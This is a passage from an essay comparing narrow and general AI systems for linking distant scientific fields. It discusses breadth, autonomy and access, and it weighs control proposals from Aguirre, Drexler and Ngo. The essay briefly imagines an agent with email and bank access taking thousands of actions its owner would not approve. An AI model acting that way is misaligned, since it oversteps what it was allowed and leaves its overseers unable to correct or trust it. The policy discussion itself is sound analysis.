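| General model that only answers questions | Wide | Propose and explain links | People may misuse its answers or give it more access |
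| General agent with laboratory access | Wide | Propose and test links | Hardest to control |

A search program is enough when a scientist can recognise a good source once she sees it, as some users of the analogy engine did.

Models that each cover a few neighbouring fields could make some important discoveries, perhaps including OpenAI's geometry proof, but covering all of science this way would be much harder. The 251 fields that Uzzi and colleagues counted form 31,375 pairs. A model of five fields covers ten pairs, so it would take at least 3,138 models to cover every pair and more than 260,000 to cover every group of three. Someone would also have to decide which model to use for each problem. Sending every problem to all of them, as an open contest does, would avoid that choice but produce thousands of answers to check.

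A general model that only answers questions loses the least breadth. Aguirre would allow such systems, which he calls passive "oracles", and Drexler's translation example shows that a system with very broad knowledge can have a limited task. The dilemma is therefore less severe if the danger comes mainly from what a system can do without supervision.

### Breadth, autonomy and access

Breadth is the range of fields in which a system is competent. Autonomy is how much it does without a person making the decisions. Access is what it can affect, such as bank accounts, other computers or laboratory equipment. A system can have any one of these without much of the others.

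Spencer Greenberg, the host of Clearer Thinking, imagines connecting a language model to his email, bank account and social media, telling it to make money, and going to sleep. By morning it might have taken 20,000 actions, including some he would never have approved. Its knowledge is the same as when it only answered questions. Aguirre finds autonomy the most worrying of the three properties he discusses, because nobody can check each step of a system that works 50 times as fast as a person.

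Limits on autonomy need not prevent long periods of reasoning. OpenAI's model searched through many ideas before it disproved Erdős's conjecture, and it did not need to operate a laboratory or spend money to do so. A rule against unsupervised action would allow such work as long as it did not also cover reasoning. Drexler's *Framework for a Hypercapable World* similarly favours directing very capable AI through structured workflows, without autonomous agents that pursue their own aims.

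But a broad system that can't act still carries risks. As Aguirre points out in *Keep The Future Human*, someone who wants a new chemical weapon today has to find willing chemists. A capable, obedient AI could remove that obstacle, and one that is good at joining fields could be especially useful because the project might draw on several. Limiting what the system can access does little to prevent misuse if its answers are dangerous.

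Such limits are also easy to undo. Making a narrow model broad takes a lot of training, but anyone who controls a broad model can connect it to email or laboratory software. Drexler accepts that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. In a later update, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, he adds that dangerous agents could emerge fairly easily in a world of services. Aguirre therefore wants strict limits on which models developers release to the public. He also wants guaranteed limits on what autonomous systems can do, with a stated and justified probability of failure. Mathematical proof could provide some of these guarantees, but he says it currently works only for fairly short programs and simple properties.

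### What each side has not proved

Advocates of linked tools have yet to show that specialists can find important distant links without a general model. Drexler shows that ordinary research can be divided well among specialists, and human specialists have made some distant links, but people share a language and a broad education that domain tools lack. If advocates allow a general model to do the linking, they need to show that its limits will last. Drexler expects leaders to keep control of major decisions, because an AI that can make excellent decisions can also give them excellent options to choose from. Ngo replies that a company has no reason to keep a chief executive who can't improve on the AI's advice. A laboratory could face similar pressure to remove its director if the director approved every experiment the AI proposed.

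Those who favour a general system have not shown that one is necessary, or that a broad system must also be autonomous. Integrated training often gives better results on known tasks, but those tasks seldom test whether a model can link distant fields. Ngo argues that a service able to combine others for any task would need a broad understanding of the world and might have to carry out plans over long periods. That is plausible for running a company, but a system that only suggests which two fields to combine could leave long-term plans to people.

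Ngo's prediction that unified agents will win also assumes that governments won't stop developers from building them. He thinks the necessary global coordination is too difficult to rely on. Aguirre thinks such coordination is possible and points out that governments already regulate almost every other industry with a large effect on the physical world. Evidence about how discoveries happen can't settle that disagreement.
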